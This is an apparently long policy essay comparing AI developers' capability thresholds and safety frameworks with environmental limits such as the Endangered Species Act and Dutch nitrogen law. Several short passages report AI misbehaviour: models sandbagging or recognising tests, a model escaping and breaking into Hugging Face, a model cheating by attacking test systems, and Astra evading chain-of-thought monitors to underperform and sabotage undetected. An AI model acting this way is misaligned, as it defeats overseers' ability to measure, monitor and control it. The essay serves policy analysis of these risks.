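The policy also requires the company to judge the cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will want more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

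progress in methods = (research work)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI triples the work and nothing else changes, progress rises by a factor of 1.8. If the company also triples its computing power for experiments, progress triples. Counting the added computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This estimate may not change whether Anthropic met its threshold, because the policy's test is only whether a substantial contribution from AI is plausible. It matters more for a government choosing what to limit, since a regulator could restrict computing power for experiments.

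Outsiders can't settle most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might speed up what the threshold is supposed to catch. But the redactions also cover Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the company based its November decision on what it expects from those models. Anyone can check Betts's forecast of warming against measured temperatures ten years later. Anthropic could allow a similar check by depositing its forecasts with METR and letting METR publish how accurate they turned out to be.

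### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

Anthropic had used a more cautious standard before. On 22 May 2025 it put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without concluding that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The company had been able to show that every earlier model was clearly below that threshold, but it could not show this for Opus 4. A firm answer would have taken more study, so Anthropic chose to add the safeguards first and study the question afterwards.

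The standard of May 2025 reverses the usual burden of proof. A developer acts unless tests show that a model is under the limit, instead of waiting until tests show that it is over.

Suppose a company releases 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Its tests identify 6 of those 10 as over the limit and 60 of the 90 safe ones as under it, and leave the other 34 unclear. If the company waits for proof of a crossing before adding safeguards, it releases 4 dangerous models without them. If it adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a crossing, it misses no dangerous models but adds unnecessary safeguards to 30 safe ones. The second standard is better if one miss does more harm than 7.5 false alarms.

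The harm done by a false alarm depends on the duty it triggers. When Anthropic's researchers tested an early version of the classifiers in 2025, it refused about 0.4 per cent more of people's ordinary requests and raised the computing cost of running the model by about 24 per cent. That expense, and the undeserved refusals some biology students surely got, are small next to the harm of a deliberate epidemic. If the duty were to stop developing new models, 30 false alarms in 100 would be ruinous, and few companies would accept the standard. The fisheries department's case fell between these two. Cutting the cod quota on suspicion in 1986 would have put people out of work, but if the suspicion had been wrong, most of the uncaught fish would still have been there to catch later.

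Under the May 2025 standard, Anthropic should have treated its research threshold as crossed in August 2026, because it already thought a doubling was plausible and so couldn't rule one out. The policy didn't require this. Under the policy, the company must observe or expect the doubling itself, and "plausible" applies only to the cause. The difference took 88 days to resolve, from the August report to the November filing.

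Acting in August would have been a fairly small burden. At this threshold Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, research much stronger security, check its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. None of this requires a pause. Some of it was already under way, since the company said in October, before it announced the crossing, that it had met its goal for finding jailbreaks. Detecting a crossing late matters less if the developer has already prepared its safeguards.

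Companies also need to monitor their safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which led it to raise its estimate of the past risk from known biological and chemical weapons. So a company can respond to a threshold in time and still have less protection than it thinks for most of a year.

### Where AI is harder to measure, and where it is easier

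The effect of a delay depends on how fast things change in the meantime. If the world warms steadily by 0.25°C a decade and we learn ten years late that it has passed 1.5°C, it will have warmed by about another quarter of a degree. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date it was judging. If the pace of progress really had doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much improvement as 32 weeks used to. A yearly survey like the one for cod would be too infrequent at that pace.

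AI tests also become less informative as models improve. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or longer, so METR couldn't give a precise figure for Mythos Preview. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once every model gets nearly full marks, tests can no longer rule out a crossing for any of them. A company that acts whenever it can't rule one out then has to add safeguards to every new model, regardless of its test results.

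Unlike cod in a fishery survey, AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A model might then behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do worse, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The problem gets worse at the threshold for automated research, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis that people use to judge the risk. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that developers at this level consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

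In other ways AI is much easier to study than a fish stock. The cod biologists got one survey a year and couldn't repeat the odd result of 1986. An evaluator can run the same test on a model a thousand times in an afternoon, vary the wording to see whether the model recognises it, and get an estimate with a far narrower range. A company that keeps its old models can also give them tests that didn't exist when it built them, whereas nobody can recount the cod of 1980 with better equipment or take new samples of seawater from 1750. Anthropic, for example, could run a new, harder set of tests on every model since 2023 and get a baseline that doesn't depend on which benchmarks were popular at the time.

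Only people with access to the models can repeat the tests. During its assessment, METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and it worked from the company's records and interviews. Repeating tests also helps less when a threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than what a single model can do. However precisely evaluators measure today's model, they have to wait for the next few models to learn whether the trend has changed.

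## What happens to a limit once it becomes expensive

A limit is easy to keep while everyone is far below it. Once it stops a project or a product, the people who stand to lose have a reason to get it changed, and some of their arguments may be good. The US Endangered Species Act, the Dutch nitrogen rules and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber-attacks have all reached that stage.

### A hard cap meets a nearly finished dam

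By 1978 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, had spent more than $100 million on the Tellico Dam and nearly finished it. The dam would flood the only known home of the snail darter, a small fish. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 barred federal agencies from endangering the survival of a listed species, with no exception for cost. In *TVA v. Hill*, the Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the Act as a hard cap, writing that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", so judges had no authority to weigh the fish against the money.

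Within five months, Congress added an escape clause by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", which consists of six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state. An agency can apply only if government biologists have concluded that its project would endanger a species and either found no safer way to carry it out or proposed one the agency won't accept. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must then find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters to a whole region or to the nation, and that the applicant has followed the rules in good faith. An exempted project still needs reasonable measures to limit the damage.

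People can make this weighted tradeoff only after they have looked for a way to avoid it. The committee also compares the project with its alternatives, so it can sometimes decide without putting a value on the species.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, because finishing it would cost more than it was worth, even ignoring the money already spent. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a clause attached to a spending bill, and the Authority flooded the valley. Congress did not know when it voted that the fish would survive, which they did because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere.

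| Year | Project | How it got past the Act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Committee's ordinary test | Construction went ahead with measures to protect whooping cranes |
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Committee refused, then Congress voted an exemption | The dam opened |
| 1992 | 13 timber sales in Oregon, in the forests of the northern spotted owl | Committee's ordinary test | Environmental groups sued, and the government later withdrew its request |
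| 2026 | Oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico | Defence secretary's finding on national security | Several groups sued |

The committee itself has therefore granted three exemptions, which matches the count in Time (2026). In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to meet at least once a quarter to consider applications, but it did not meet until 31 March 2026.

The 2026 exemption relied on a different provision of the Act, which requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security. Nobody had used that provision before, according to Harvard EELP's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026). The committee met and voted within 15 minutes (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, call it the broadest exemption in the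 law's history. It covers existing leases and any issued through 2029, and a lease can last 40 years.

The species most at risk is Rice's whale, with a population of 51 in the government's latest estimate. In 2025 federal biologists found that Gulf drilling could threaten its survival without precautions, such as measures to stop ships from hitting the whales. According to the Congressional Research Service, oil companies had been taking the required precautions. So a reasonable alternative was already in use, and the exemption would probably have failed the first condition of the ordinary test.

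Defence secretary Pete Hegseth argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt production and so disrupt military operations. The worry had some basis, because a court had thrown out the biologists' previous assessment in 2024 and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could stop or seriously slow all work in the Gulf. But the biologists finished the new assessment in time. The environmental law group Earthjustice says in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that officials had not denied a single permit because of the Act. The Lens adds in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026) that the Gulf supplies only about 15 per cent of American oil.

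For 47 years the ordinary test kept exemptions rare, and applicants had to argue for them project by project. The national security provision has no such test, and its first use exempted an entire industry in the region. Anyone who adds an escape clause to a limit should worry most about the condition that is easiest to meet, because people will try to use that one.

### Dutch nitrogen and the reductions that had not happened yet

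Manure, traffic and industry release nitrogen compounds that settle on nature reserves and fertilise them. Grasses then crowd out heather, and bog mosses die. A habitat's *critical load* is the amount of nitrogen that can settle on it each year without risking significant damage. European scientists put it at 5 to 10 kilograms per hectare for a raised bog. Much of the protected land in the Netherlands receives more nitrogen than its critical load.

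European law lets a government approve a project only if it is certain that the project won't harm a protected site. Where a site is already over its critical load, this rules out almost any farm, road or housing estate that adds nitrogen. In 2015 the Dutch government introduced a permit programme so that such projects could go ahead. It expected cleaner barns and other measures to reduce nitrogen, and let new projects use part of that reduction before it happened.

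Suppose a bog can bear 7 kilograms and receives 15. The government expects that to fall to 13 and lets new projects use half of that reduction. If the forecast is right, the bog ends up with 14 kilograms, which is an improvement. If the reductions never come, it ends up with 16. The projects keep their permits even if the forecast is wrong, so the risk falls on the bog.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a government may count the benefit of such measures only if that benefit is certain when the permit is assessed. In May 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, annulled the programme on that ground. The press reported that about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects were in doubt. The government cut the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour to make some room for nitrogen emissions from housing, and farmers blocked roads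 with tractors.

Politicians first responded by making the limit more explicit. A law that took effect in 2021 required 40 per cent of the nitrogen-sensitive land in protected areas to be below its critical load by 2025, 50 per cent by 2030 and 74 per cent by 2035. When the government fell behind, Greenpeace sued. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to meet the 50 per cent target by the end of 2030, starting with the most vulnerable habitats, or pay €10 million. The state appealed.

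By then a new coalition had agreed to take the critical load out of the law. In 2025 its agriculture minister, Femke Wiersma, proposed replacing it with emissions targets, under which farms would cut their emissions by 42 to 46 per cent by 2035. The coalition collapsed that June before parliament had passed the change, so the critical load stayed in the law and the court's order still stood.

Part of this proposal has a respectable argument behind it. In 2020 an official committee led by the scientist Leen Hordijk found that the model behind Dutch permits was good enough for national policy but not for judging a single farm's effect on a single hectare. A farmer can control how much nitrogen leaves the barn, and an inspector can check it. Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred rules about practices for the same reason. The model's imprecision at the local scale is a reason to change how officials issue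 permits, but it doesn't show that a bog can bear more nitrogen or justify moving the deadline from 2030 to 2035.

Replacing the national target would also change less than its supporters hoped. European law, which the Dutch parliament can't repeal, would still forbid the government from letting protected habitats deteriorate, and judges could still use the critical load as evidence of deterioration.

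### What OpenAI promised at the Critical level

OpenAI set its Critical level itself, without the backing of any outside legislature. The company can change the level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, rated a model Critical for cyber-attacks if it could either find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in all software without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI has kept the second condition since. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would develop a Critical model further only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to High, and would release it only if they brought the risk down to Medium. Work to make the model safer could continue in the meantime.

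One of the framework's examples closely resembles what happened in 2026. In the example, staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards can keep the risk at High.

OpenAI replaced these rules in April 2025. Two months earlier, in an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) had announced that it was revising its thresholds and safeguards. The table compares the two versions.

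| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a Critical model can exploit zero-days | All software | Many well-defended critical systems | Stricter, since a model gets there sooner |
| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for this level | Different |
| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Vaguer |
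| How to judge the safeguards | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | An internal group weighs the evidence for each safeguard | Harder for outsiders to check |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a suitable point, if forecasts suggest a severe risk | Weaker |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Independent tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Weaker |

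OpenAI had a good reason for at least one of these changes. Its old way of judging safeguards was flawed, as the company said. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a hacking test and so look safe, even if a determined attacker could get past the refusals. Examining each safeguard separately can reveal that weakness. But the change also removed a fixed standard that the company had to meet, and an outsider cannot tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimize" how much risk is left.

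The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection at the time, finding it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that OpenAI had also removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the critical risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. An appendix to the new version lists 12 key changes. It mentions the removal of persuasion and the new way of judging safeguards, but not the dropped promise of audits or the new definition of a Critical model for cyber-attacks.

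The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI explained that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI did not update the framework in time. Events moved quickly in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI models in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

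| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and announced that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
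| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public, with tighter access to its most advanced hacking abilities |

OpenAI published its August notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a day after reaching its conclusion. It used the standard of "cannot rule out", so it acted before it had proof, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

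The evidence grew stronger over the following weeks. Astra got full marks on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

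OpenAI made only two targets public, fewer than the "many" in the definition. The company could therefore have argued that Astra was only High. It deserves credit for choosing the stricter reading, at some disadvantage to itself.

OpenAI also devoted considerable resources to safeguards. It cut off risky work from the internet and other internal systems, and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running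 the monitored models. Before the break-in, the company had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Constantin reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored, because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities.

Users also bear some of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

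It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt. The 2025 framework required it to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it designated Astra as Critical.

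OpenAI can reasonably say that it kept to the text. The duty to halt applied to a model that had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had put new requirements in place before it said that Astra had reached that level. It also waited for those requirements before restarting the large run, whereas the Dutch government had issued permits on the basis of reductions that had not yet happened. But OpenAI decided when the halt would start and what would end it. A company in that position can always finish its safeguards before it designates the model Critical, so that the halt never takes effect. The two-week pause, which was a fuller stop, followed an accident rather than a test result.

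### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI's case for release rests partly on comparisons with Sol. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

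These are large improvements, but Sol was only a High model. A model that can do more damage needs better safeguards than its predecessor just to keep the risk the same. With an 8.5 per cent failure rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, if the attempts were independent. They are not really independent, and the attacker would still have to evade the classifiers and account monitoring. Nobody outside the company can combine these layers into an estimate of the remaining risk, and the framework doesn't specify how low that risk would have to be.

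One of the layers has also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and it deserves credit for publishing the finding. Still, a developer that relies on monitoring has less margin for error when the model is both more dangerous and harder to monitor.

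Astra's developers and users faced stricter safeguards than those of any earlier OpenAI model, and the written rule for when to stop was weaker than it sounded. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards lowered the risk two levels, from Critical to Medium, before releasing the model. It might have managed that, since the old framework counted limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, but it has not published such a result.

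OpenAI is revising the framework mainly because models can now do harm while a company is still training and testing them, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and it wants the framework to cover training as well as release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also stressed that it was tightening its standards as models became more capable, not merely reacting to the break-in. OpenAI's later post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, and says a framework to codify such practices is in preparation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release. None of these posts binds the company as its framework does, so the revised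 framework will show which of the emergency measures OpenAI means to keep.

### Telling learning from retreat

All three limits changed, or nearly changed, soon after they became expensive. That timing looks suspicious, but people also learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 came two months before the company announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology, where the old release rule would have started to matter. A company would have acted then whether it wanted to escape the rule or had just discovered that the rule didn't work, so the two motives are hard to separate.

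The procedure for changing a limit determines how much evidence outsiders get:

| Limit | Who can lift or change it | What the public sees | Who can overrule the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act | Congress for the law, the committee for a project, the defence secretary for national security | A vote and a published decision | Courts, unless Congress itself changed the law |
| Dutch critical load | Parliament for the national targets | A bill, official advice and a debate | Courts applying European law |
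| OpenAI's Critical level | The chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints, after advice from an internal group | A new version and the company's own summary of key changes | OpenAI's board |

OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its internal group and can also decide without them. The company has kept its freedom to make such changes as the law has caught up. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties separately and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which it will continue to "use and evolve". That approach goes beyond the law in places, which is welcome, but the company can withdraw the extra protection without asking anyone.

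A public procedure doesn't prevent a retreat from a limit, but it lets anyone compare the decision with the recorded reasons and see whether new evidence explains it. Congress exempted the Tellico dam after its own committee had found the project a waste of money, and no new evidence about the fish or the dam explains the vote. In the Gulf case, the defence secretary justified the exemption by citing lawsuits and said nothing new about what the whale could survive. In the Dutch case, the evidence that local calculations were imprecise supports a new way of issuing permits, but the only support for a later deadline is the cost to farmers.

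OpenAI learned something real about the danger in 2026, and so far it has responded by adding safeguards. It also judged Astra by a definition it had written 16 months earlier, when it had no such model to sell, which is better than rewriting the definition after the product was finished. But it hadn't defined adequate safeguards in advance, so it had to decide what counted as adequate when the product was ready to sell. The company could still make its decision easier to check by running Astra through the 2023 test, with the safeguards on, and publishing whether the remaining risk was rated Medium.

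## Whether one party can keep a limit when its rivals do not

A developer gives up more by keeping a limit that its competitors don't keep. Customers it turns away can buy a rival's model, and the rival may cause the disaster the limit was meant to prevent. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for no longer promising to stop unilaterally.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

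Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it turned harder measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry that it would not promise to follow alone.

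Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a lone pause helps depends on how rivals react. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless rival's have a 3 per cent chance, or about 4 per cent in total. If the careful developer pauses, its 1 per cent disappears, but some of its customers and researchers may move to the rival, which then grows faster and takes more risks. The pause makes the world safer if the rival's risk stays below about 4 per cent, and more dangerous if it rises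 above that. Nobody has measured how strongly one developer's pause affects another, so Anthropic has shown only that a lone pause could backfire.

GovAI reports that Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a bad incentive to avoid declaring that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Under Anthropic's old policy, the next threshold for automated research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's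 sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. An outsider can't tell whether the duty to explain had influenced Anthropic's judgement, which is a good reason to worry about the incentive to decide that a threshold hasn't been crossed.

American landowners have faced a similar incentive. The Endangered Species Act restricts logging where red-cockaded woodpeckers live, and the birds need old pines. In 2003 the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that owners of North Carolina forest near woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, apparently to keep the birds from moving in. From 1995 the government offered "safe harbor" agreements, which placed no extra restrictions on owners who attracted more birds but kept the protection for birds already there. Anthropic could similarly have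 kept its promise to pause while making an early declaration less disruptive, for example by allowing itself a fixed period to add safeguards before any work had to stop.

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives further reasons. The company had hoped to persuade governments and rivals to act too by showing them evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and a laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards were also beyond the ability of any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

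### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy still makes conditional promises about the harder measures. If Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are following its industry recommendations, it will follow them too. GovAI adds that Anthropic may also adopt stronger measures if it has a clear lead. If there is strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar.

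The old policy had been conditional as well. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

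The important change is where Anthropic starts. Under the old rule, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do more. In an industry with just two developers, each willing to match the other, both would keep strong safeguards under the old rule because neither would give the other a reason to change. Under the new rule, both would keep weaker safeguards for the same reason. The old rule has a weakness too, since a single developer that ignores it can lead everyone else to lower their safeguards. Anthropic expected that and wrote the new policy accordingly, but gave up the chance that others would follow its example and strengthen their safeguards.

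Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first disliked the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk. They argued that a pause would have sent a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas publishing a report that called the risk too high and then carrying on would cause much less alarm. They also expected other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's framework, to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argued that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. It could also have added promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

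They eventually partly defended the change by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it expected to fall behind if it did. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the last option because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. They were also less worried than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

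Their defence is reasonable as a judgement about honesty, but it leaves out a middle option. A company can promise to pause for a few weeks, long enough to warn governments and challenge rivals to join, without promising to stay paused while its rivals continue. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some of their work in 2026, so short delays were evidently feasible.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 partly addressed GovAI's complaint that Anthropic was assessing itself. It let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. Version 3.4, from July, was still the newest when Anthropic updated the policy's web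 page on 2 December.

### How comparing with rivals can raise the accepted risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's risk reports must cover both overall and marginal risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the argument for going ahead because the marginal risk is small as "you should see the other guy". If Anthropic goes ahead partly for that reason, its board and the Trust must approve the report.

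If several developers reason this way, the total risk can gradually rise. Suppose two companies each accept a new model as long as its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is no more than half a percentage point above that of the rival's latest model. The first company's model carries a 1 per cent risk, the rival's next model 1.5 per cent, and the first company's next 2 per cent. After eight such increases the risk is 5 per cent, even though every release met the rule and neither company ever decided that 5 per cent was acceptable.

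Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If criminals can already use a rival's model to write attack software, withholding an equally capable model protects hardly anybody. This argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second model that might escape its developer's control adds another chance of disaster, however dangerous the first one is. A developer could therefore consider marginal risk when assessing misuse, but also keep a limit on overall risk. The Dutch courts in effect applied such a limit to nitrogen, however little each new farm added.

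### Experiments with a known and an unknown danger point

Anthropic's claim that nobody can be expected to hold back alone is about how people behave when a loss depends on what everyone does, which economists have tested with money. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player had €20 at stake and another €11 to spend on chips for a common fund. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip in the fund paid every player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

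A fair share was 15 chips, which cost a player €6. If the other nine pay their share, the tenth can spend €6 to avoid losing €15, so paying is also in that player's own interest. If the others pay nothing, any chips the tenth contributes are wasted. The players therefore only need to trust one another enough to pay, which economists call a *coordination* problem. Eight of the ten groups that knew the danger point contributed enough to avoid the loss.

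Other groups knew only that the danger point lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip cuts the chance of the loss by 1 percentage point. A chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to the player who buys it, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the payment. It is worth €2 to the group, because all ten players benefit. So the group does best if it contributes all 200 chips, while each player does best by leaving the others to pay, which is called *free-riding*. Because of free-riding, these groups contributed so little that the loss was certain or almost certain.

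When players instead knew that the danger point was 150 but were unsure of the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, they cooperated about as well as before.

Before paying, the players also proposed a target for the group and pledged contributions, but neither was binding. Groups that were uncertain where the danger point lay agreed on ambitious targets, pledged less than the targets required, and paid less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg thought this explained why governments could endorse a limit on global warming and then fail to act on it.

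In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), they varied how wide the uncertain range was. Cooperation did not decline steadily as the range widened. It changed abruptly at a dividing line, as the arithmetic for a €1 chip predicts:

| Range for the danger point | Fall in the chance of loss per chip | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
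| 145 to 155 | 10 points | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | 5 points | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | €0.20 | €2.00 |

A player who trusts the others should buy the chip in the first row and refuse it in the other two. With these stakes, the best choice changes at a range of about 16 chips. Groups with narrower ranges often avoided the loss, while groups with wider ranges almost never did.

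Nobody knows the danger points for AI to within 10 percent, so the experiments suggest that developers will endorse common limits and then exceed them. But the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, a chip would be worth €1.55 to its buyer even with a range from 100 to 200, and buying one would again be in a player's own interest. A developer that believed the next step had a noticeable chance of killing everyone would have a selfish reason to hold back as long as its rivals did too. But developers may disagree about that chance, or expect the benefits of being first to outweigh it, and either would bring back free-riding.

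In the game, the players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. Restraint is more fragile in AI if the danger comes from the most capable model in the world, because one developer's extra caution then cannot make up for another's recklessness. But only a handful of companies can build such a model, and they have opportunities to build trust that students who play once for small sums do not. The companies deal with one another repeatedly, and each can hire the others' engineers and test their products.

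An agreed limit doesn't by itself solve the players' problem. A group unsure where the danger point lies could agree to contribute 150 chips in total, but if one player contributed less and the total came to 149, that player would suffer no particular loss. The limit has the effect of a known danger point only if somebody imposes a loss on those who break it.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

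The countries that protected the ozone layer faced the same problem. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica but couldn't give a safe level for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Any country could have kept producing CFCs while others paid for substitutes.

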